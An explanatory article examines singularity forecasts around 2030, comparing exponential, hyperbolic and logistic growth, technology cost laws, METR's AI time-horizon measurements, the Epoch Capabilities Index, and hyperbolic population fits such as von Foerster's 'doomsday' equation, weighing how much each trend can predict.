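# Accelerating technology, the singularity forecast for around 2030, and whether AI can be stopped

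## What the acceleration and singularity claims say

The technological singularity is a supposed future break in human history that would follow the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, most probably in machines. Writers disagree about what would happen and why. Most connect the break with the older observation that technology changes faster now than it did centuries ago, and several well-known forecasts place it around 2030. Writers often add that competition between companies and states makes it unavoidable.

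### Three claims with separate grounds

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made all three claims in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He observed that computer hardware had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for decades, and inferred that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within about thirty years, between 2005 and 2030. He then argued that if the singularity can happen, it will, because advances in automation give their owners such an advantage that banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

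These claims rest on different grounds, so one can be wrong even if the others are right. The acceleration claim rests on measurements of past hardware. The claim about a break also assumes that sufficiently powerful hardware makes superhuman intelligence achievable. Vinge himself described how this might go wrong. Engineers might build very powerful computers but fail to automate the design work that further progress requires, and no machine would ever "wake up". In that case, decades of real acceleration would not have led to a break. A break could also happen even if chip progress stopped, because one of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence is the biological improvement of the human brain, which does not depend on the hardware curve.

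Vinge's argument that AI cannot be stopped is based on rivalry, so it would apply equally to a technology that improved by the same small amount every year. Not everyone who accepts that AI is improving quickly concludes that it cannot be stopped. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, plots the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time. The plot shows exponential growth. Advocating a slowdown makes sense only if one is possible, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit the plot with helping to set off such advocacy, including by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

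### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

"Acceleration" can mean several kinds of growth, which lead to very different futures. In the equations below, x is the quantity that grows, t is time, x₀ is the starting value and k is a positive constant.

Exponential growth follows dx/dt = kx. The yearly increase is a fixed percentage of the current amount, so every doubling takes the same time, about 0.69/k. The solution, x = x₀e^(kt), is finite at every date.

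Hyperbolic growth follows dx/dt = kx², so the percentage growth rate, kx, rises with x, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The solution is x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t). As t approaches 1/(kx₀), the denominator approaches zero and x goes to infinity. That date is a mathematical singularity, which is a property of the formula rather than an event.

Logistic growth follows an S-curve with a ceiling L, described by dx/dt = kx(1 − x/L). While x is far below L, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. x increases fastest at half the ceiling, the inflection point, and then levels off towards L.

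If a quantity grows hyperbolically and its first doubling takes 20 years, the next ones take 10, 5 and 2.5 years, so after 37.5 years it is 16 times its starting value. Infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years, because the series 20 + 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … sums to 20/(1 − ½) = 40. An exponential with a 20-year doubling time doubles only twice in those 40 years. The table compares both with a logistic curve that has a ceiling of 10. All three start at 1 and reach 2 in year 20.

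| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.43 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 | 2.83 | 4 | 2.73 |
| 37.5 | 3.67 | 16 | 3.37 |
| 40 | 4 | infinite | 3.60 |
| 100 | 32 | no value | 8.7 |

No population or economy can become infinite, so a hyperbolic law must stop holding some time before the date when it predicts infinite size. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, accept this and interpret the date as a transition to a qualitatively new behaviour, which the finite size of the system will smooth out. The fitted curve does not show what the new behaviour would be, and is as consistent with stagnation as with superintelligence.

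### Why early data fit all three curves

Ten years into the example, the three curves differ by about 7 per cent, which is less than the error in many historical series. The S-curve is especially hard to identify early because its ceiling barely affects growth at first. When x has reached 1 per cent of the ceiling, the percentage growth rate is 0.99k instead of k, so an observer would have to measure growth to within one part in a hundred to detect the ceiling. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, found that S-curves often fit past data very well but forecast badly unless the data span the inflection point.

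Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. The curve fitted the points far more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340, but the comparison favours the S-curve because they chose it to minimise that error, while METR fitted its line to logarithms. They conceded that data alone could not rule out either shape. A logistic curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection point, so their fit implied that progress would soon flatten. METR kept adding data points up to Claude Mythos in May 2026, and Nguyen and Fithian, who reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, do not challenge the exponential rise. This counts against that particular S-curve but cannot exclude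 one with a higher ceiling.

Ge and colleagues also offered a reason why a plateau might stay hidden. If overall capability is the product of several component technologies, each with its own S-curve and each starting later than the last, it keeps growing steeply until the last component passes its inflection point, then levels off. They proposed that the basic language model was one such component and that trained step-by-step reasoning was the next. On this view, smooth exponential growth has depended on new breakthroughs arriving in time, and it does not guarantee another.

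The choice of curve matters most for dates. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four curves to the same results and found that they described the past about equally well. The average date for an AI system to reach a time horizon of 125 years was July 2032 under exponential growth and December 2029 under one faster-than-exponential curve; under the S-curve, AI systems almost never reached it. A reader objected that data going back to 2019 would distinguish between the curves, so Moss refitted them with the older AI models included, and the scores still barely differed. Moss also tried a curve with a mathematical singularity, but the estimated date of the singularity stayed where Moss's starting assumptions had put it, so the data had contributed nothing to the estimate.

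A forecasting model from the AI Futures Project has the same problem. One parameter, d, sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. Growth is exponential when d = 1. When d is below 1, growth is faster and approaches an asymptote, for the same reason as in the 40-year example. If each doubling took 0.92 times as long as the one before, all of them together would take 12.5 times as long as the first. A LessWrong post, *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, reports that changing d from 0.92 to 1 moves the model's date for superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. METR (2026) sees a good argument that growth will eventually become faster than exponential, but cautions that there is little data on how much faster.

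Whether the doubling time is constant can also depend on what the vertical axis measures. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI systems, so a jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

### How the word came into use

The term "singularity" entered the discussion through *John von Neumann*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanisław Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend about how technology kept advancing faster. Humanity seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark appears among anecdotes about von Neumann's opinions and habits, and Ulam mentions no thinking machines, date or law of growth in it. Vinge wrote that von Neumann appeared to have normal progress in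 mind.

The idea of machines that design better machines came from the British statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that later writers usually date to 1965, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought this depended on what people did. He opened the paper by making human survival depend on the machine's "early construction", which he would have had little reason to urge if construction were certain.

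Vinge linked the word "singularity" to machine intelligence, first in a 1983 magazine article and a 1986 novel, then in his 1993 essay. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it there would be only "a glut of technical riches". He also reported that science-fiction writers had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations now ended in something they could not imagine.

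In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) returned the emphasis to acceleration. The book's first chapter, *The Six Epochs*, defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil presents Ulam's paraphrase as von Neumann's own words and reads into it the thesis that progress is exponential. He is explicit that his singularity is not a mathematical one, since growth rates "remain finite, although extraordinarily large". His estimate for the twenty-first century, on the order of twenty thousand years of progress at the pace of 2000, is also finite. Even the "double exponential" growth that he finds in computing, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, is finite at every date.

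Kurzweil also relies on a "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and then explosive. An exponential curve has no such point, because its percentage growth is the same everywhere and the apparent bend moves when the graph's scale changes. The knee may still describe when people start to notice a trend.

### Three meanings and the evidence each needs

By 2007 people were conflating these usages. In a blog post that year for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, separated them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

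The school of accelerating change, whose chief advocate is Kurzweil, claims that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong version adds that change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, which people can use to date future inventions fairly precisely. Yudkowsky used the term "event horizon" for the limit to prediction, an idea he attributed to Vinge. It holds that minds better than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction. In the strong version, nobody can predict anything about that future without being as intelligent as those minds. The intelligence explosion, an idea from Good and Yudkowsky himself, holds that minds that improve minds form a feedback loop. The strong version claims that this loop will quickly produce superintelligence, before it reaches any physical limit.

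Yudkowsky mainly argued that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, extending today's hardware trend to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, means making predictions beyond the event horizon. It also assumes that progress keeps its old pace after much faster minds have taken it over, which contradicts the explosion thesis. He dismissed another definition, from an old document of the Extropian movement, because it came with no argument. That definition placed the singularity at the inflection point in the middle of an S-curve, when technology develops fastest and is about to slow down.

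Price curves for computing and lists of historical milestones can support the claim that change is accelerating, and the strong form of that claim may predict when a given amount of computing power will arrive. Forecasting a singularity around 2030 also requires assuming that this much computing power is enough for human-level AI and that an abrupt change follows. Curves fitted to world population or economic output may also produce a date, but their formulas don't include machine intelligence. The case for runaway AI research depends on an intelligence explosion, and strong evidence for one would be doubling times that shorten because AI systems do more of the work. METR's plot shows a roughly constant doubling time, so it is good evidence of rapid progress on software tasks but weak evidence of such a feedback loop.

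Doubts about whether people could confine a superhuman system draw on the idea that people can't predict what it would do. The strong version of this idea goes too far, because people can sometimes predict an outcome without knowing the moves that lead to it. Yudkowsky's example was the chess computer Deep Blue. To know where it would move, a person would have to play at its level, but even a weak player can predict quite safely that Deep Blue will beat him.

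None of the three meanings includes the claim that AI can't be stopped. Kurzweil sets out his law of accelerating returns in the second chapter of his book and discusses "relinquishment", or giving up dangerous technologies, only in the eighth. A short doubling time would leave governments less time to act, so acceleration affects whether they succeed. But whether they could act at all depends on how many actors can build the technology, what each gains by going first, and whether rivals can check on one another, and a growth curve doesn't measure any of these.

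## Exponential trends in technology and how well they predict

Most quantitative forecasts of technology use either Moore's law, which relates progress to time, or Wright's law, which relates it to total production to date. Researchers have tested both on dozens of technologies, so we know roughly how far ahead such trends are reliable.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years. Researchers have since extended his law from chips to costs in general, as in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010), where it means an exponential fall in cost with time:

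y = y₀e^(−μt)

Here y is the cost of one unit, y₀ is its starting value, t is time in years and μ is the yearly rate of decline.

The American engineer Theodore Wright published his law in 1936, in a paper on the cost of aeroplanes. It holds that cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production x, the number of units ever made, doubles:

y = Bx^(−w)

B is the cost of the first unit and w sets the speed of learning. If w is 0.32, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by about 20 per cent. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright considered only improvements in manufacturing a fixed design. Later researchers apply his law to products whose designs keep changing.

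The two laws are hard to tell apart when production grows exponentially. If x = x₀e^(gt), then Wright's law becomes y = Bx₀^(−w)e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with μ = wg. For example, if cumulative production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent, the cost falls by 20 per cent every two years and both laws fit the data perfectly.

Wright's law and Moore's law diverge once production slows. If cumulative production now takes ten years to double, Wright's law predicts a 20 per cent fall in cost over that decade, while Moore's law still predicts 67 per cent. This matters for the claim that progress can't be stopped, because Wright's law predicts that costs fall only as long as people keep making the product, while Moore's law predicts that they fall whatever anyone does.

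### Tests on past data

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Béla Nagy, J. Doyne Farmer and colleagues compared six proposed laws using cost and production data for 62 technologies. They tested the laws by hindcasting, which meant cutting each series off at a past year, fitting each law to the earlier data only, and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. They repeated this for other cut-off years.

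Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law "not far behind", according to the summary quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019). Nagy and colleagues measured error as the gap between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs, so forecasting double the true cost counts the same as forecasting half of it. The square root of this error grew linearly with the forecasting horizon, typically by 2.5 per cent per year, so the error itself grew faster than linearly. They also found that production tends to grow exponentially, which explains why the two laws performed so similarly.

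A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), reached nearly the same result. When one law predicted too high a cost, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount. Wright's law was slightly better at the longest horizons, but few forecasts extended that far. So it is hard to tell from the data whether production drives progress or merely accompanies it.

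Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how much confidence a forecast deserves. They modelled the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it falls by an average amount μ (the drift), plus or minus a random shock with standard deviation σ. The shocks are permanent, so a year in which cost falls less than average raises the starting point for every following year.

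The error band widens for two reasons. Over τ years, independent shocks add up to a variance of σ²τ. The forecaster also has to estimate μ from past data, and with m past yearly changes the estimate has a variance of σ²/m. The same mistake about μ recurs every year, so after τ years it contributes σ²τ²/m. The total variance is

σ²(τ + τ²/m)

Take a product that costs 100 today, with μ = 0.10, σ = 0.15 and 30 years of past data. These are illustrative values.

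| Years ahead | Central forecast | 95 per cent band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 67 to 122 |
| 5 | 61 | 30 to 123 |
| 10 | 37 | 13 to 108 |
| 20 | 14 | 2.5 to 74 |

Although the central forecast falls steadily, the band ten years out includes a cost slightly above today's. The date when the cost will reach a given level is even more uncertain. The central forecast reaches a tenth of today's cost after 23 years, but the lower edge of the band gets there after about 11 years and the upper edge after about 65.

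Farmer and Lafond's full model also includes the carry-over of part of one year's shock into the next, which widens the band further. They tested it by hindcasting on 53 technologies and found that, after rescaling, the errors for different technologies and horizons followed the same distribution. This is good evidence that technological trends are useful for forecasting, and that forecasters can estimate in advance how large their errors are likely to be. The sample is favourable, though, because they kept only technologies with a statistically significant rate of improvement, and technologies that fail early rarely leave a long series of prices.

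### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil proposed the law of accelerating returns to explain why such trends should continue, and even speed up. He argues that each technology follows an S-curve. As it nears its ceiling, pressure builds for a replacement, which starts its own S-curve. A line drawn over the tops of the successive curves keeps rising exponentially. He also argues that the rate of growth itself rises, because people use the products of each stage to create the next.

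His main evidence is the number of calculations per second that a thousand dollars buys. He traced it through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits.

The claim about S-curves fits computing well. Processor clock speeds rose for decades, then levelled off in the mid-2000s, mainly because faster chips produced too much heat. Chip designers turned to processors that do many calculations in parallel, so total computing power continued to grow. This shift is an example of the succession Kurzweil describes.

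The claim that a successor will always arrive is weaker. Pressure gives engineers a reason to look for a replacement, but it doesn't guarantee that physics allows one or that customers will pay for it. Airliners got faster until Concorde, which flew at twice the speed of sound and left service in 2003 without a successor. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* reports that the construction cost of American coal power stations fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990 and then levelled off. Drawing the envelope for computing in hindsight means choosing a field where replacements did arrive. Ge and colleagues' model of AI progress has the same gap, since its exponential lasts only as long as new components appear in time.

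Kurzweil's evidence for a rising growth rate was that the doubling time for computing per dollar had fallen from about three years in the early twentieth century to about one year by its end. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus instead found a major break in the trend around the Second World War. A single break like this can look like steady acceleration on a chart of the whole century. Later data are a harder problem for Kurzweil, because his law implies that doubling times should have kept shrinking. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu found that computing power per dollar doubled only about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021 for graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs.

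### Whether progress is getting harder

A smooth trend may also hide a rising cost. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues treated growth as the product of two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers. Chip density had grown at a steady rate of about 35 per cent a year, but by 2014 keeping up that rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips had therefore fallen by almost 7 per cent a year, halving about once a decade. The paper also found that research productivity had fallen in work on crop yields, in medical research and in the American economy as a whole.

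A forecaster who extrapolates Moore's law also assumes, usually without saying so, that research effort will keep growing. If the number of researchers stayed constant and their productivity halved each decade, growth of 35 per cent a year would fall to about 17 per cent after ten years. AI progress also depends on growing inputs, since developers have increased the computing power they use for training several-fold each year.

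A defender of Kurzweil can reply that growing investment is part of his mechanism, since success attracts money and talent. That is a fair description of the chip industry, but no industry can increase its share of the world's researchers forever. AI systems could remove this limit by doing the research themselves, though this would be a new source of growth, not a continuation of the old one. A defender could also argue that new fields open up as research within each field becomes less productive. Bloom and colleagues anticipated this objection, and found that research productivity was falling across the economy and in most of the firms they examined.

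In *Additive Growth* (2022), Thomas Philippon questions the standard Bloom and colleagues used. He argues that productivity in many countries has followed a straight line more closely than an exponential. If each year's research normally adds a fixed amount to productivity, percentage growth will fall even when ideas are no harder to find. This weakens Bloom and colleagues' explanation for the decline, but it doesn't support expecting exponential growth from a constant effort.

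Other economists argue that progress has already slowed. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, Robert Gordon (2016) describes the century from 1870 to 1970 as unique, because electricity, running water, the car and modern medicine transformed daily life and could do so only once. He supports this with growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more labour and capital do not explain. In the United States it averaged about 1.9 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970, but only about 0.4 per cent from 2004 to 2014. Tyler Cowen (2011), in *The Great Stagnation*, argues that the country had used up its "low-hanging fruit", such as free land and bright children who had received little schooling. Unlike Gordon, he expected new technology to end the stagnation eventually.

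One explanation for slow productivity growth is that the benefits of new technology arrive late. The economic historian Paul David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, showed that American factories took about four decades to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign buildings and ways of working. Computers and AI may follow the same pattern. Chad Syverson (2017), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, found the slowdown far too large for uncounted free digital services to explain.

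Transistor counts kept doubling throughout the slowdown in Gordon's figures, so the figures are consistent with Moore's law. They show that one technology can improve exponentially for decades while the economy grows slowly.

### METR's time horizons

For AI, forecasters most often use METR's time horizon, which is based on tasks whose answers a program can check. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt most of them, and takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, and the time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses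 that the result measures how difficult a task is, not how long an AI system works. Systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

If h is the 50 per cent horizon and d is the human time for a task, the fitted curve has the form

chance of success = 1/(1 + (d/h)^β)

where β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The choice of 50 per cent has a large effect. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR's first results for that model gave a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success and just 27 minutes at 80 per cent. These values imply a β of only about 0.6, so success declines gradually across a wide range of task lengths.

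According to Globaia, an online dashboard of AI data, the leading horizon on the current version of the test, Time Horizon 1.1, reached roughly 17 hours in April 2026 and has doubled every 129 days since 2023. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, puts growth before 2024 at about threefold a year, or a doubling about every 230 days.

METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. To find the task length at which an agent succeeds 50 per cent of the time, it needs enough shorter tasks and enough longer ones at which the agent often fails. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most tasks in the original test took people eight hours or less. Once an agent solves nearly all the tasks, the estimate depends on a handful of long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. A single faulty task can then move the estimate by hours. Even for Claude Opus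 4.5, the upper end of METR's range exceeded 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data.

METR returned to this problem on 20 November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described AI capabilities as increasingly difficult to measure. METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful.

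### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, takes a broader approach. Its Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. Any single benchmark stops being informative once the best models score close to 100 per cent. Epoch therefore estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, using a curve of the form

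expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. Models tested on different benchmarks can be compared as long as other models were tested on some benchmarks from each set.

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) to 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) to 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. The index also has the same flaws as its benchmarks, including that developers can train models for particular tests.

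Epoch AI found that the highest score had risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. According to Globaia, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score by November 2026, at 174. The rise from 150 to 174 took about 15 months, a rate of 19 points a year. This is faster than the trend, but it depends on one new model and may not last.

When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year means a doubling every 130 days, almost exactly the figure from METR's own data. The two measures therefore agree, but the index rises in a straight line while the time horizon grows exponentially, so whether AI progress looks steady or explosive depends partly on the unit.

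The slope has also changed within a few years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the index began growing 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around the time developers began training models to reason step by step. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. Extrapolating the trend from 2022 and 2023 would have underestimated later progress.

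The trend may have changed again since. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR examined internal data at the AI company Anthropic and found that scores on the company's own version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from other companies, the figure dropped to 1.4. METR also cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). That would make the later pace look more exceptional than it was.

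### Why a trend does not date an event

A trend can predict when an event will happen if the event is a point on the scale being measured. Chess players and chess programs both have ratings, so forecasters could see how far the programs' ratings had to rise to match the world champion's. In 1990 Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997.

There is no agreed point on METR's scale or Epoch's that marks human-level AI. The table shows when a horizon of 17 hours in April 2026 would reach three possible thresholds if it kept doubling every 129 days.

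| Threshold, in human working time | Hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 167 | June 2027 |
| One year | 2,000 | September 2028 |
| A 40-year career | 80,000 | July 2030 |

The same trend gives dates three years apart depending on the threshold, and METR's data provide no basis for choosing one threshold over another. Requiring 80 per cent success would add more than a year to each date if the gap between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons stayed as wide as it was for Claude Opus 4.5. The starting value is also above 16 hours, the limit up to which METR considers its measurements reliable, and the calculation assumes a constant doubling time.

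Even a correct forecast of the horizon might be of little use for predicting how well AI will do ordinary work. METR says an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate jobs. The people in its tests have no background knowledge of the project, so, like new hires, they take longer than experienced staff would. The tasks are also tidier than most work, which involves other people and has goals that a program can't check. METR expects horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work, so we can't tell from the average on software tasks when the last important human advantage will disappear.

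There is now some direct evidence of a gap between benchmark results and real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He found that the length of research task that AI completed at OpenAI with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than those forecasts implied. Four months at one company can't establish a long-term rate. But if the gap persists, forecasts based on the benchmark trend will give dates that are too early for real research, even if the trend continues.

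## Population and output growth that extrapolates to a date near 2030

A hyperbola reaches infinity at a date fixed by its formula, whereas an exponential trend gives a date only once someone has chosen a threshold. Researchers have fitted hyperbolas to world population, economic output and lists of historical milestones, and several of these curves reach infinity within a few decades of 2030. Most of the population and output data cover the period before computers, so the fits look like independent support for a singularity around 2030.

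### The doomsday equation

The best-known date, Friday 13 November 2026, comes from a paper in the journal *Science* by three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from the S-curve that biologists use for animal populations, whose growth slows as the animals compete for food. They argued that people are different because they communicate. People can form coalitions, until the whole population behaves like one player in a game against nature. A larger coalition plays better, so the growth rate should rise with population:

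a = a₀N^(1/k)

Here N is the population, a is its yearly growth rate, and a₀ and k are constants. Since dN/dt = aN, the solution is

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where K is another constant and t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite. They called t₀ "doomsday".

To estimate the constants they searched the literature for figures on world population and left out any that seemed to repeat one another. They worked with 24 estimates from the time of Christ to 1958, and the best fit was

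N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

Its typical error was about 7 per cent. Because k is almost exactly 1, the curve is nearly a simple hyperbola, and each doubling takes about half the time left before doomsday. They also claimed that the date was stable, and that with the population figures of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

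The fraction 0.87 falls in mid-November, but the margin of error was 5.5 years either way, so the fit gave no basis for naming a day. The physicist Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, explains the choice of 13 November as a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. Von Foerster did not expect an infinite population, according to Time's 1960 news report *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*. His paper also ran the formula backwards, which put the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

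The paper's serious argument was for birth control. Von Foerster and colleagues thought that food technology would keep up with population, so famine would not stop the growth and people would have to stop it themselves. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would keep the average family at just over two children. Their forecast held only if population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, and they hoped it would not.

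It did not. The formula gives 47 billion people for the start of 2023, and doomsday passed with a little over 8 billion alive.

### Why growth might rise with population

Von Foerster and colleagues assumed that larger populations grow faster but had no economic model of why. The economist Michael Kremer supplied one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). In his model, more people have more ideas, those ideas raise output, and the higher output feeds a still larger population.

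Output in the model depends on technology A, population N and a fixed amount of land:

Y = AN^α

α is a constant between 0 and 1, so each additional worker adds less than the one before. Income per person is Y/N = AN^(α−1), which falls as population grows.

The model then follows Thomas Malthus, the economist who held that the food supply limits population. If income is above some subsistence level ȳ, population grows, and if it is below, population shrinks. It settles where income equals ȳ, which gives N = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α)). Better technology therefore produces more people and leaves each of them as poor as before. In growth rates,

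(1/N)dN/dt = (1/(1−α)) × (1/A)dA/dt

With α = 2/3, for example, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people.

Ideas close the loop. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and an invention costs the same however many people go on to use it. Twice as many people therefore make twice as many inventions, and everyone benefits from all of them. If g is research productivity per person, technology grows at the rate

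(1/A)dA/dt = gN

Putting this into the previous equation gives (1/N)dN/dt = gN/(1−α), and multiplying both sides by N gives

dN/dt = (g/(1−α))N²

This is hyperbolic growth. The growth rate has one factor of N because a larger population has more parents, as in ordinary exponential growth, and a second because it has more inventors.

Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates going back a million years. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more annual population growth, and population size accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates. If growth had kept rising with population at that rate, the population would have gone from 3.0 billion in 1960 to infinity around 2023, close to von Foerster's date. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another, a test that doesn't depend on the shape of one worldwide curve.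 Those with more land, and hence more people at the start, had faster technological change, as the model predicts.

The N² law stopped fitting the data soon after von Foerster and colleagues published it. In Kremer's table, population grew by 2.02 per cent a year in the 1960s and by 1.81 per cent a year in the 1980s. Population rose by almost half between 1960 and 1980, so under the law the growth rate should have risen to about 3 per cent.

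A fuller version of Kremer's model accounts for the change. People can have only so many children, so once technology improves fast enough, output grows faster than population and income per person rises. At high incomes people choose smaller families, partly because education takes longer and women's time is worth more. The feedback that produces the hyperbola therefore also ends it by raising incomes, without famine or environmental collapse.

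### Yakovenko's singularity in 2030

Yakovenko repeated the exercise with population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that no single curve fits the whole period. Growth was roughly exponential until about 3000 BCE, then accelerated slowly until about 1700. It was hyperbolic only from about 1700 to 2000. For this last period he fitted

N = 0.443/(e^((2030 − t)/593) − 1)

with N in billions. Close to 2030 the exponential term is almost a straight line, so the formula turns into a simple hyperbola that reaches infinity in that year.

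For 1960, (2030 − 1960)/593 is 0.118, the denominator is 0.125 and N is about 3.5 billion. For 2023, the denominator is only 0.0119 and N is about 37 billion. To keep N finite, Yakovenko changed the formula so that population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and then declines. The table compares both versions with the actual counts.

| Year | Formula with a singularity (billions) | Formula with a peak (billions) | Actual count (billions) |
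|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 2023 | 37 | 8.0 | 8.06 |

The version with a singularity was moderately wrong in 1960, but by 2023 it was too high by a factor of more than four. A hyperbola can describe three centuries well and still be useless for the last few decades before its singularity, the period a forecaster cares about.

The date depends just as much on the period chosen. Yakovenko's curve for the years before 1700 reaches infinity in 3130. The date near 2030 comes from fitting the three centuries in which the Industrial Revolution spread, and Yakovenko attributes the faster growth in that period to fossil fuels.

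His predicted peak is also doubtful. He replaced 2030 − t, the time left until the old singularity date, with an expression that is smallest at that date, so the modified formula peaks there whatever the data. The decline mirrors the rise, so population would fall to 5.82 billion by 2062, its modelled level in 1998. The calculation does not model births, deaths or the ages of people now alive.

In its 2024 report, the United Nations, which projects births and deaths by age and country, projected that world population would peak in the mid-2080s at about 10.3 billion. Yakovenko replies that the UN has been moving its peak closer to the present, and that 2030 is roughly compatible with the low scenarios in its 2022 report. He adds that a delay of a decade or two would be tiny on the scale of human history. That is true, but allowing for such a delay removes the precision that made the forecast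 interesting. His maximum is only about 170 million above the 2023 population. World population was growing by roughly 70 million a year at the time, so it would pass his maximum before the end of 2026 unless growth slowed abruptly.

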